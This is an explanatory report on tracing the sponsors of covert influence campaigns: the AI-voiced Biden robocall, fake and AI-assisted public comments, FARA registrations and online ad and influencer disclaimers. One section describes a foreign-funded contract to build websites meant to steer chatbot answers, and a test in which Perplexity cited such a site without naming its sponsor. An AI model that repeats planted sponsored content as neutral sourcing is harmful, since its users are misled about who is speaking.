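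Kramer also had Voice Broadcasting "spoof" the calls, which means displaying a number that isn't the caller's. The number belonged to the mobile phone of a former state Democratic Party chair, who was treasurer of a super PAC asking people to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer found her through the super PAC's FEC filings, which are meant to show voters who is behind a campaign, and used her number to disguise the source of his own calls.

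### Following the calls back

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed them, but spoofing changes only the number on the recipient's screen. A call usually passes through several carriers, and each one records which company handed it over, partly because carriers bill one another. Tracers start with a call that a voter received, ask the voter's carrier where it came from, and then question each earlier carrier in turn until they reach the one that first put the call on the network. The Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry body that the FCC has selected for the job, runs these searches.

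| Date in 2024 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 21 January | The calls go out, and confused recipients start ringing the former party chair at dinner |
| 22 January | She reports the calls to the state attorney general's office, and the White House confirms that the recording is fake |
| 23 January | New Hampshire votes |
| 31 January | The traceback group identifies Lingo, and Life as its customer |
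| 6 February | The FCC orders Lingo to stop carrying illegal calls, and New Hampshire sends Life a similar order |
| 7 February | Life, answering a subpoena, names Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer |
| 23 February | NBC News reports that the magician made the recording for Kramer |
| 26 February | Kramer publicly admits that he was responsible |

Traceback led investigators only to Life. They then needed subpoenas, and they were lucky that Life could also respond on behalf of Voice Broadcasting. If the two firms had been unrelated, identifying Kramer would probably have taken another round of requests.

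Carriers cooperate because failing to do so can put them out of business. On 6 February the FCC announced that if Lingo did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours, other carriers could refuse all its traffic, and a carrier can't operate if no others accept its calls.

Even so, investigators did not learn Kramer's name until 15 days after the vote. Voters learned on the Monday before the vote that Biden had not made the call, which was probably more useful to someone deciding whether to turn out.

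Investigators could also have traced Kramer through the AI software. Pindrop, a voice-analysis company, concluded that the recording was made with ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs' records would presumably have led to the magician, who knew Kramer. But no rule like the one for phone carriers requires AI companies to answer tracing requests, and the magician might have deleted his emails, as he says Kramer asked him to.

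### What a carrier's signature certifies

Carriers must also sign and grade the calls they put on the network, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. An "A" means the carrier knows its customer and the customer has the right to use the number on display. Lingo told the FCC that it had carried 3,978 of the calls and that all of them got an A, according to CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine*.

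Lingo had relied on a certificate in which Life promised to identify its customers and vouched for their numbers. The number came from Kramer, so each company in the chain passed on an assurance that nobody had checked. Arizona's disclosure law has the same weakness because it lets a group rely on what its donors say about where their money came from.

The false grade made other carriers less likely to flag the calls as spoofed. The signature still helped investigators, because a signed call identifies the carrier that signed it, whatever the grade. The FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine and accused Lingo of making no effort to verify the number. FCC commissioner Nathan Simington replied that Lingo had probably met industry standards, because the FCC had never spelled out what checking a customer involves. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to tighter checks.

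### Kramer's unpaid fine

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It started from $1,000 a call, doubled that because he had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified.

New Hampshire also prosecuted him, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. According to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), his lawyers argued that the state's suppression law didn't cover the primary, because the Democratic National Committee had not approved it and it was only a straw poll. They added that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate there. Nobody at the trial disputed that he had arranged the calls, so the acquittal casts no doubt on how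 investigators traced them.

The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the calls sued him separately. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge found, among other things, a breach of a state law that requires recorded political messages to identify who is paying. The law was already in force when the calls went out, but voters did not learn who was paying because a disclaimer rule depends on the caller to obey it.

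Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' allegations as true. In November 2025 it awarded each voter $7,500 and barred him nationwide from doing the same thing again. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he told reporters he would not pay the voters either, because a jury had already acquitted him.

Kramer has less reason to pay the FCC now than when it fined him. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to issue such fines, but only because they aren't binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a person who ignores an FCC fine owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which can ignore the FCC's findings. No interest builds up in the meantime. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so it has until September 2029 to sue Kramer.

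If it does sue, the defence that worked in 2025 would help much less. The caller ID law prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, so it doesn't matter whether the primary was official. Kramer has admitted choosing the number deliberately, so the argument would be about his motive, which he says was to warn the country about AI. The FCC's order records that he stayed silent for weeks and took responsibility only after the magician had gone public, which fits poorly with that explanation.

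### Did anyone stand behind Kramer?

At the time of the calls, Kramer was working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination. The campaign had hired Kramer to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Kramer has said that the campaign knew nothing about the calls and that he wasn't acting for anyone else. The FCC's order identifies no other sponsor, and the messages it cites show Kramer giving the instructions himself.

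That is reasonable evidence that Kramer acted alone, but not proof, because his emails to Voice Broadcasting would look the same if a client had telephoned him first. Investigators would normally look for a payment, but this recording cost only $150, which Kramer's father sent through a payment app. A consultant can afford that without a client, so the absence of a large payment is only weak evidence that Kramer had no client.

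Tracing a call through carriers' records leads to whoever ordered it. If Dunn's consultant had used Voice Broadcasting to attack Baker, the same steps would have identified the consultant in about the same time. Someone would then have had to make the consultant name Citizens for Open Rivers and the nonprofit name Dunn.

### Millions of comments at 49 cents each

An earlier campaign targeted the FCC without using modern AI. In 2017, the agency was preparing to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million public comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) recounts that one was submitted under the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had been dead for seven years.

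Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T, Comcast and industry associations, had spent $4.2 million on comments supporting repeal. It hired "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, six of these firms were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards for commenting, but instead made up the comments using real consumers' names. One copied its names from a data breach posted online. The campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each, plus half a million letters to Congress.

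The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* reported that internal documents showed the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The group hid the industry's part in the campaign.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* points out that its reporters had described much of the scheme in 2019. The New York attorney general's office later established the whole chain, using evidence that reporters cannot demand. Its report, *Fake Comments*, lists tens of thousands of internal emails, along with planning documents, bank records and invoices. Because the firms had billed for their work, the paperwork linked the comments to the sponsors. The office published its findings in May 2021, nearly four years after the comments and more than three after the repeal.

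The office also traced 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality to a 19-year-old college student who had used software to submit them under false names. It never found the origin of another 1.6 million, many with addresses outside the United States, possibly because New York's attorney general has limited means of getting records from abroad.

### The sponsors who did not know

Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million. Three more firms agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). These payments total more than Broadband for America spent on the whole campaign.

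The broadband companies paid no penalty. The attorney general's office found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud" and therefore concluded that they had not broken New York law. But it criticised them for ignoring warning signs and wrote that the conduct of the companies and their lobbying firm "raises serious concerns", a passage Law&Crime quotes.

Investigators knew the sponsor's name, the amount spent and the motive in this case, which is more than they know in almost any other. The chain of firms still protected the sponsor, because each firm had been told only to deliver comments and the fraud happened at the far end. Not asking for proof that the commenters were real kept the sponsor safe, since a sponsor who asked might have discovered the fraud and become liable.

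Dunn could easily use this. He could tell Citizens for Open Rivers that he would love to see 20,000 anglers write in about the dredging rule, and leave the rest to others. If the software company then invented the anglers, he could truthfully say he had thought they were real.

Kramer had no such protection. He had designed the deception, so there was no doubt about what he knew. The federal law on automated calls also holds people liable for what their agents do, and the magistrate judge found him liable for calls that Voice Broadcasting and Life had physically placed. A similar rule for public comments would have made the broadband group liable for what its lead generators did, regardless of what it knew.

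The objection to such a rule is that some sponsors are victims. A small charity might pay a vendor to collect comments from its supporters without knowing that the vendor was padding the total. Holding the charity liable for the fraud seems harsh and might discourage honest groups from hiring vendors at all. A rule covering only sponsors who ignored obvious signs of fraud would spare the charity, although lawyers would argue about what counts as obvious.

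The attorney general recommended that groups make sure people have consented before submitting comments in their names. This would also make it easier to show what a sponsor knew, because a sponsor with no consent records would find it hard to claim it had been careful.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. The board, whose agenda items normally draw a handful of comments, had received more than 20,000 opposing the rules.

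Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the messages came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Public records requests confirmed CiviClick's role. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired the company, was easy to identify because he had boasted about the campaign in a sponsored article in a trade magazine. If he had kept quiet, reporters would have had only the name of the software.

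Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid or how much. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm with more than 100 clients, including Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company publicly opposed the rules. These facts do not show that Sempra or the gas company paid for the emails, since Klink also runs his own firm and the rules had many other opponents.

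The number of fake emails is also unclear. The district's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails, and five replied. Two had sent their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample of everyone named, the share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may not be a random sample, because people whose names were used without permission have more reason to reply.

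Takemura reports other odd signs in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the news site Canary Media. Several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address. Another message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, the 20,000 messages could be genuine responses from about 4% of them. But Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance and had hit its targets early both times. A vendor with good data might be able to promise a certain number of citizens' letters, but the promise would be safer if the vendor could write any missing letters itself. A sponsor who heard such a guarantee would have had a reason to ask how it worked.

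No one has shown that AI wrote the comments, either. Clevinger denies using it in this campaign, though he confirms that his company sells AI tools that personalise messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial.

In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators had caught the net neutrality fraud because it was crude, and that AI would remove the crudeness. The Los Angeles case only partly supports this. The volume of comments made staff suspicious, and fluent writing would not have hidden the volume or the shared email address. It would make it harder to tell which individual comments to doubt.

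The emails' effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But a federal prosecutor had also warned the board that he would challenge restrictions on gas appliances in court, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, and some objected to the cost of new electrical work at home.

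### Chevron's payment to the Bay Area Council

Around San Francisco, by contrast, the public record includes a possible funder and an amount, but the link to the comments is missing.

The Bay Area Air District was due to enforce a rule phasing out gas water heaters, which would eventually affect 2.8 million homes. It received dozens of emails asking for more economic studies first, and in spring 2026 its staff recommended a year's delay. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), published in DeSmog, a climate news site, reports that at least 85 of the emails came from a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Takemura cites San Francisco Chronicle reporting that ten people whose names were on opposition comments said they had never sent them.

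Lobbying filings show that Chevron, the oil company, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron belongs to the council and has a refinery that the air district regulates. The company did not respond to Green's request for comment, and the council's spokesman did not answer her question about what the money was for.

The dates weaken the link, because Takemura describes the disputed Bay Area emails as arriving in 2025, months before the quarter when Chevron paid. If these are the same letters, the payment could have covered an earlier bill, paid for later lobbying, or been unrelated. A caption on Green's article states that Chevron helped back an AI campaign, which goes further than the filings. It is also unclear how the company used AI in the letters.

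As with FirstEnergy's payments in Ohio, it would probably take witnesses or internal records to show what Chevron's money was for.

### Powers that nobody has used

New York got its information by demanding emails and invoices. California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney could seek the same kinds of records about the CiviClick campaign, and environmental groups asked them to. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the request in the spring of 2026.

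A few documents would settle most of the dispute. CiviClick's invoice to Klink would show the price, and Klink's invoice to his client would show the sponsor, or at least the next intermediary. CiviClick's logs should show whether anyone switched on the AI tools, and its consent records should show whether the other people named had agreed to write. The air district put its effort into emailing 172 members of the public, who knew less about the campaign than the vendor did.

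In the telephone case, officials could ask Lingo where a call came from without opening a fraud investigation. An agency that gets a suspicious email has no routine way to ask the company that sent it the same question.

### California's SB 1159

The CiviClick and Bay Area campaigns prompted California's legislature to pass SB 1159, a bill by Senator Christopher Cabaldon. The final votes were 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, and the bill went to the governor on 28 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159*.

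Under the bill, an AI system is not a "person" with a right to comment at public meetings, request public records or take part in certain environmental reviews. An agency could therefore disregard comments that software submits on its own behalf. The Los Angeles comments, however, carried the names of people, and a consultant had ordered them. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the definition does not apply to his campaign.

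The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, shows another gap. The bill let agencies check submissions with the detection tools that a separate state law makes large AI companies provide. Those tools have to cover images, audio and video. The disputed comments were emails. (California's older law on bots doesn't help either, because it covers sales and elections and not rulemaking.)

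The committee proposed a more useful addition, which would make it unlawful to falsely claim that a real person had taken part. If the final version keeps that wording, it could apply to a vendor that signs letters for people who never saw them, whether or not it used AI. The question of whether the client knew, which protected the broadband companies, would still arise.

Two groups that defend privacy and press freedom opposed the bill, arguing that it would hinder genuine participants without doing much about fraud. Some people with disabilities rely on AI to draft comments, and the committee proposed protecting that use. But an agency using a detection tool on a large volume of emails might still discard some of their comments.

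The bill, as the committee described it, would not require anyone who pays for 20,000 comments to disclose the payment, although Senator Christopher Cabaldon said in a statement from his office that "public comment is not for sale in California."

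## Do foreign-agent rules reach AI campaigns run through contractors?

Senator Cabaldon's bill would let whoever pays for 20,000 comments stay anonymous. If the payer were foreign, the much older Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) might already require the consultant to name them. FARA puts the duty to disclose on the people hired to persuade, who often know more about the sponsor than a regulator could find out.

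### How the duty passes down a chain

Suppose Dunn's dredging company were Canadian and supplied most of the money that Citizens for Open Rivers spends. The consultant's only client is an American nonprofit, but he could still be the company's agent if he did political or publicity work in the United States in the company's interests. The statute, which the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* reprints, covers anyone who acts at the request of a foreign principal or of an organisation that a foreign principal directs, controls or mostly funds. He could be an agent even if he worked for free, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*.

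He would have to swear to a statement naming the foreign principal, its owners, and any foreign government that directs or finances it. He would also have to list his employees, report what he had received and spent over the past 60 days, and attach his contracts or describe the terms of any oral agreement. A campaign finance report could show Joan that one organisation had paid another, and the contract could also show her what the client had asked for.

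The statute exempts diplomats, lawyers representing clients in court, some religious and academic work, and news organisations that are at least 80% American-owned and take no foreign direction or subsidy. It also exempts private, nonpolitical trade and "other activities not serving predominantly a foreign interest". The consultant would struggle to show that a campaign using 400 fake anglers was nonpolitical, but the company might argue that the campaign mainly serves its American dredging business. Another exemption covers people who register as lobbyists under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires much less detail. Lobbyists for private companies can use this exemption, but it generally isn't available for work on behalf of foreign governments.

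A wilful failure to register can bring a $10,000 fine as well as prison. Some lesser offences, including a missing label, carry up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. If the consultant didn't know the money was Canadian, prosecutors would have no criminal case against him, though the Justice Department could ask a judge to order him to register.

### Clock Tower X

In September 2025, Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered a new company, Clock Tower X, with the Department of Justice. The company had signed a contract ten days earlier with Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract* (2026). Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, reported that Havas was working for Israel's foreign ministry through the Israeli government's advertising agency.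 Two intermediaries therefore stood between the ministry and Parscale, but the department's index of filings still lists his client as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH".

Other registrants have named only the intermediary. In 2016 Bijan Rafiekian's consulting firm worked on a campaign against a Turkish cleric living in the United States. The firm later registered and listed a Dutch company as its only foreign principal. Prosecutors argued that Turkish officials had approved the budget and received regular updates. A jury convicted Rafiekian in 2019, but the Justice Department dropped the case in 2023 after further litigation, according to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale.

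Parscale's contract was unusually explicit about AI. It called for websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations" (GPT is the type of model behind ChatGPT). Chatbots that search the web build their answers partly from the pages they find, so a client can try to influence those answers by publishing pages. Outsiders would normally have to infer such a plan from the websites.

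*Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that the contract also called for Clock Tower X to make at least 100 videos, graphics and other pieces a month, plus 5,000 variants of them, and to have ads shown at least 50 million times a month for under $2 per thousand showings. At that price, 50 million showings cost less than $100,000, while Havas was paying $1.5 million a month, so the contract's most precise target accounts for little of the money.

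Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* describes a December filing that raised the campaign's contract from $6 million to $9 million. A Clock Tower X (2026) exhibit filed on 7 June 2026 lists seven monthly sums of $4.5 million, from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. The schedule is dated 2 June, after the first two of those months had ended.

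The June exhibit is much less informative than the first contract. It gives the campaign's aim as combating antisemitism, describes the work as "Monthly fee for services", and labels all seven sums "Digital Advertising". It does not mention the chatbot part of the plan, and even someone who had read both documents could not tell how much of the $31.5 million went towards it.

Clock Tower X also has to file what it publishes, and the Justice Department's index shows 38 such filings between 29 May and 2 August 2026. The articles cover much more than antisemitism. The Washington Examiner, in *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT...*, counted 11 websites, with names such as Econora and Justorium, and hundreds of pages of articles supporting the war in Iran.

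Reporters have used the filings to follow money and staff further down the chain. *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) traced payments from Parscale to companies belonging to his longtime allies. Individual workers also file short forms. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* reported that the news site Drop Site had linked two of them to a Republican Senate campaign in Michigan. These links aren't evidence that Israel had any part in the Senate race, but the forms made it possible to ask whether it did.

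### What readers and chatbot users learned

Each website had a notice in its footer, so readers who scrolled to the bottom could learn the sponsor's name. The notice on an article from the site Allyvia, as Clock Tower X filed it in February 2026, states that the company distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel" and refers readers to the Justice Department. It doesn't mention Havas, or that the publisher hoped to influence chatbots.

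A chatbot can repeat the article without the footer. According to YAC News, Drop Site published a test in July 2026 in which someone asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered yes, with Allyvia as its top source, and gave no sign that a government had paid for the site. This account is second-hand, and YAC News used Anthropic's Claude to help draft it.

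One answer can't show that the campaign changed anything, because Perplexity might have answered yes without Allyvia. Testing this would require asking the same questions many times, with and without the campaign's websites among the search results. The Washington Examiner's reporters could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the websites in the spring, though Anthropic told them that Claude's search results vary over time.

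Under its contract, Clock Tower X was judged partly on "sentiment movement" among the people it reached. Any measurements of that movement would be the best evidence of whether the campaign worked, but FARA requires agents to report their activities and money, not their success. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) gives the only hint, relaying a Time magazine report that officials in Jerusalem were frustrated and thought that things had "only gotten worse". Poulson also found a video on Allyvia's front page with 364 views. That would be low for an ordinary website, but a site meant for chatbots doesn't need many human visitors.

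"You didn't 'uncover' anything," Parscale told the Washington Examiner, arguing that the filings already disclosed the websites and the work. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said the work corrected Iranian falsehoods. He has a strong case on disclosure, since he named his client, filed the contract and labelled the sites. Perplexity had taken no instructions from Israel, so FARA did not require it to pass the label on.

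Congress hoped the original foreign-agent bill would deter foreign propaganda with a "spotlight of pitiless publicity," according to the House report cited in Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA.us*. But Israel's monthly spending through Clock Tower X tripled while reporters were writing about it.

Another firm, SKDKnickerbocker, had a $600,000 contract through Havas that included a plan for automated accounts to spread pro-Israel posts. It denied ever running them. Its withdrawal is weak evidence of deterrence. Shaw writes that it left amid a backlash, but Responsible Statecraft dates its withdrawal from the register to late August 2025, more than two weeks before Shaw's investigation appeared. Three new firms, including Clock Tower X, registered through Havas that September, so the work moved to other contractors anyway.

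More registrations followed. The Jerusalem Post reports that Piro, a firm that also works through Havas, disclosed a $100,000 order in July 2026 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative". YAC News reports that a think tank Piro ran for Israel published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days. *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that on 28 October, six days before the midterms, a company called Starboard filed for a $500,000 Israeli campaign. The filing was public before the vote, but voters had very little time to hear about it.

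### Tenet Media

In September 2024 a federal grand jury charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. According to FARA.us' *Two Employees of Russian State-Controlled Media Outlet Indicted*, they allegedly used fake personas and shell companies to send nearly $10 million to Tenet Media, a Tennessee company. Tenet hired well-known conservative commentators and posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew over 16 million views on YouTube and never mentioned RT.

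Hacking But Legal's *Paid, Hidden, and Legal*, an essay on covert sponsorship, summarises the contracts and messages in the indictment. One contract offered $400,000 a month for four weekly videos, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Tenet's founders allegedly told people the money came from a European financier, Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist, while privately calling their investors "the Russians". The government describes the commentators as victims of the deception.

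If the allegations are true, Tenet should have registered, and its filing would have disclosed the sponsor that prosecutors needed an investigation to find. The indictment charged nobody in the United States. FARA.us listed the two Russians charged as still at large, and a 2026 essay by Hacking But Legal describes them as living in Moscow, beyond the reach of an American trial, so no court has tested the allegations. The case made the alleged sponsorship public, but only after the videos had been running for months.

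FARA would not have applied if an American billionaire had sent the same money through the same shell companies. Dunn is American, so his consultant does not have to register under it.

### Enforcement before and after 2025

FARA.us counts criminal cases by period:

| Period | Criminal cases | People and groups charged | Convictions and guilty pleas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second World War era | 19 | 61 | 36 |
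| 1946–1966 | 12 | 27 | 13 |
| 1967–1987 | 2 | At least 2 | 0 |
| 1988–2018 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

*The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, by the law firm Saul Ewing, recounts that the Justice Department's inspector general criticised this long neglect in 2016. Prosecutions increased in the following years. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA cases only over conduct resembling traditional espionage, and told the FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. Because of her order, prosecutors asked a judge to drop the FARA-related charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, and the judge agreed that August.

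The government also closed or shrank the offices that looked for covert campaigns. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force, created in 2017. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025, and the director of national intelligence announced in August that she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. These cuts may matter more than the limit on prosecutions. Prosecutors can bring an old case once the policy changes, but if investigators never noticed a campaign, the evidence may no longer exist by then.

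Enforcement has continued, though Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that most of that year's public cases had begun under the previous administration. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of failing to register for lobbying under a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company. He was convicted even though his client was a company rather than the Venezuelan government.

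In September 2025, a presidential memorandum called for FARA investigations of nonprofits and Americans with close ties to foreign governments or foundations. Hacking But Legal interprets this as a shift in the law's use from foreign operations to the president's opponents. Whatever the intention, the law is broad enough that groups taking foreign grants now have reason to worry, while a firm like Tenet faces less risk than it did in 2024.

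In September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public warning about the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) that the warning might signal more cases, after a year with few.

The regulations may change too. In January 2025 the department proposed new ones, including labelling rules for social media and a narrower exemption for commercial work. In August 2026 it said it was considering a final version with many of those proposals. But Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department now expects to widen the exemptions companies and law firms rely on, while clarifying how to label digital media. The department gave no date. Clearer labelling rules might settle where a notice belongs on a website, but they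 would not have changed the result of the Perplexity test unless they also covered material that passes through a chatbot. Wider exemptions would give the Canadian version of Dunn's company a better chance of avoiding registration.

### Registers in other countries

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme began in December 2018. It covers lobbying, political communication and spending on behalf of foreign governments, foreign political organisations, and companies or people linked to them. It does not cover ordinary foreign companies, so a Canadian equivalent of Dunn would not have to register. As in the United States, deliberately avoiding registration can lead to prison. Parliament's intelligence and security committee concluded in March 2024 that the scheme had significant flaws and had failed to achieve its purpose.

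The United Kingdom's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. Anyone who makes an agreement with a foreign government to carry out political influence work in the UK, or to arrange for others to do it, has 28 days to register. Stricter rules apply to work directed by states that ministers name, starting with Russia and Iran. If the Israeli campaign had taken place in the UK, the duty to register would have fallen first on Havas, which dealt with the government, and the register would have shown a summary instead of the contract.

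The British scheme also covers public communications only when it isn't reasonably clear that a foreign power is behind them. Allyvia's footer might therefore be enough to take the website outside the scheme. That makes sense for people who read the site, since they can see the sponsor's name. But chatbot users would not see the name, and nobody would have the contract that explained what the website was for.

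Under a directive the European Commission proposed in December 2023, people paid to influence policy or public debate on behalf of governments outside the EU would have to register. Those who broke the rules would face administrative fines rather than prison. Many charities objected that governments could use such a register to stigmatise groups with foreign funding, as Russia has done with its own "foreign agent" law.

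Nebraska's register for agents of hostile states and terrorist organisations received no registrations in its first six months, to March 2026 (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026). This could mean either that Nebraska had no such agents or that none of them filed.

### Who files

Firms like Clock Tower X have good reasons to register. Parscale is a public figure with a company in Ohio, and his client is an American ally that can tolerate being named. Filing does him little harm and removes the risk of prison for failing to register. RT had the opposite incentives, because conservative commentators would probably have refused its money if they had known it was Russian.

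Registered agents can also leave activities out of their filings. Barry Bennett, a consultant, registered as an agent of Qatar's embassy. He then secretly ran a second company, Yemen Watch, which spent $773,000 attacking Qatar's rival Saudi Arabia and appeared in none of his filings. The Department of Justice's *Recent Cases* records that he and an associate agreed to correct the filings and pay a total of $125,000, about 16% of what the campaign cost.

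AI could reduce the number of people with a reason to register under FARA. The law applies to agents who act within the United States, and foreign sponsors have usually needed such agents because American audiences trust American voices. Tenet had to hire commentators and run an office in Tennessee. An operator in Tel Aviv or Moscow who creates a few hundred versions of Pete needs nobody in the country, and a firm like STOIC could argue that posting from abroad isn't acting within the United States. Even if a court disagreed, there would be no American employee to arrest, and nobody on the payroll would have a reason to ask a lawyer about registering.

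## Do labels on adverts, influencers and AI content name the sponsor?

Where FARA does not apply, as in Walter Dunn's case, Joan might still learn something from a notice on the message. Depending on what the consultant buys, that could be a disclaimer on an ad, an influencer's statement that they were paid, or an AI label.

### Paid ads

Under a rule in force since March 2023, political committees must put a disclaimer on the online ads they pay to place. Other groups, such as Citizens for Open Rivers, must do so if their ads urge people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, or ask for contributions. According to the FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022), people must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking, and in a video it must stay on screen for at least four seconds. If the full disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of the ad,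 a shorter one can give the payer's name, or a familiar abbreviation of it, with a link to the rest.

An online ad telling people to call Baker about river jobs would need no notice under this rule, as long as the nonprofit wasn't a political committee. Meta and Google fill part of the gap. Since 2018 both have required American political advertisers to prove who they are and show who paid, and both keep the ads in a public library. Facebook also applies its rules to ads about social issues, which should cover river jobs.

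At first Facebook did little to check the payer's name. In 2018 VICE News applied to run ads in the names of all 100 US senators, and Facebook approved every application. *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) covered the library's first year and found that more than half of the pages in it had never given a payer's name. Ads without that name cost at least $37 million. The paper also identified 16 clusters of apparently inauthentic pages, which together had spent over $4 million.

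An ad enters the library only if the advertiser declares it political or Facebook detects that it is. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Victor Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues tested Facebook's detection on 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. Facebook missed 61% more undeclared political ads than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the ads it flagged were not political. The sample included only advertisers who had run political ads that Facebook knew about, so the audit could not count those who, like a careful consultant, had never declared one.

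Ad libraries still have gaps. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its ad library left out the legal entity paying for an ad. But even a complete library would list Citizens for Open Rivers as the payer, because it bought the ad.

### Paid influencers

The consultant could also replace Pete with a real angler who has 200,000 followers. The disclaimer rule could apply if he paid Instagram to show her post to more people, but it would not apply if he paid only her. Under the FEC's *Commission updates regulations to address technological advances* (2024), a message is "promoted for a fee" only when the money goes to a website, app or advertising platform to increase the message's reach.

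The rule's accompanying explanation specifically exempts a committee that pays someone to create a post for their own followers. All six commissioners voted for the rule, although Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard criticised this part of it. Influencers can decide for themselves whether to mention the payment, as Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported when the rule was a draft.

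Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to end the exemption. It traces the reasoning behind the exemption to 2006, when the commission decided that bloggers need not disclose payments, apparently because the campaigns paying them already had to report the money. That reasoning holds only if the report identifies the blogger. In 2024 the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million for "digital consulting" to Village Marketing Agency, a firm that does not appear to list the influencers it works with. The FEC received the petition in October 2025, when it had no quorum to consider it.

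*Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, traces a payment from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California to Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers. The campaign hired Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid Greene $21,500 through his agency, UnderCurrent. Reporters could follow the money through all three firms because California makes campaigns report payments to subcontractors.

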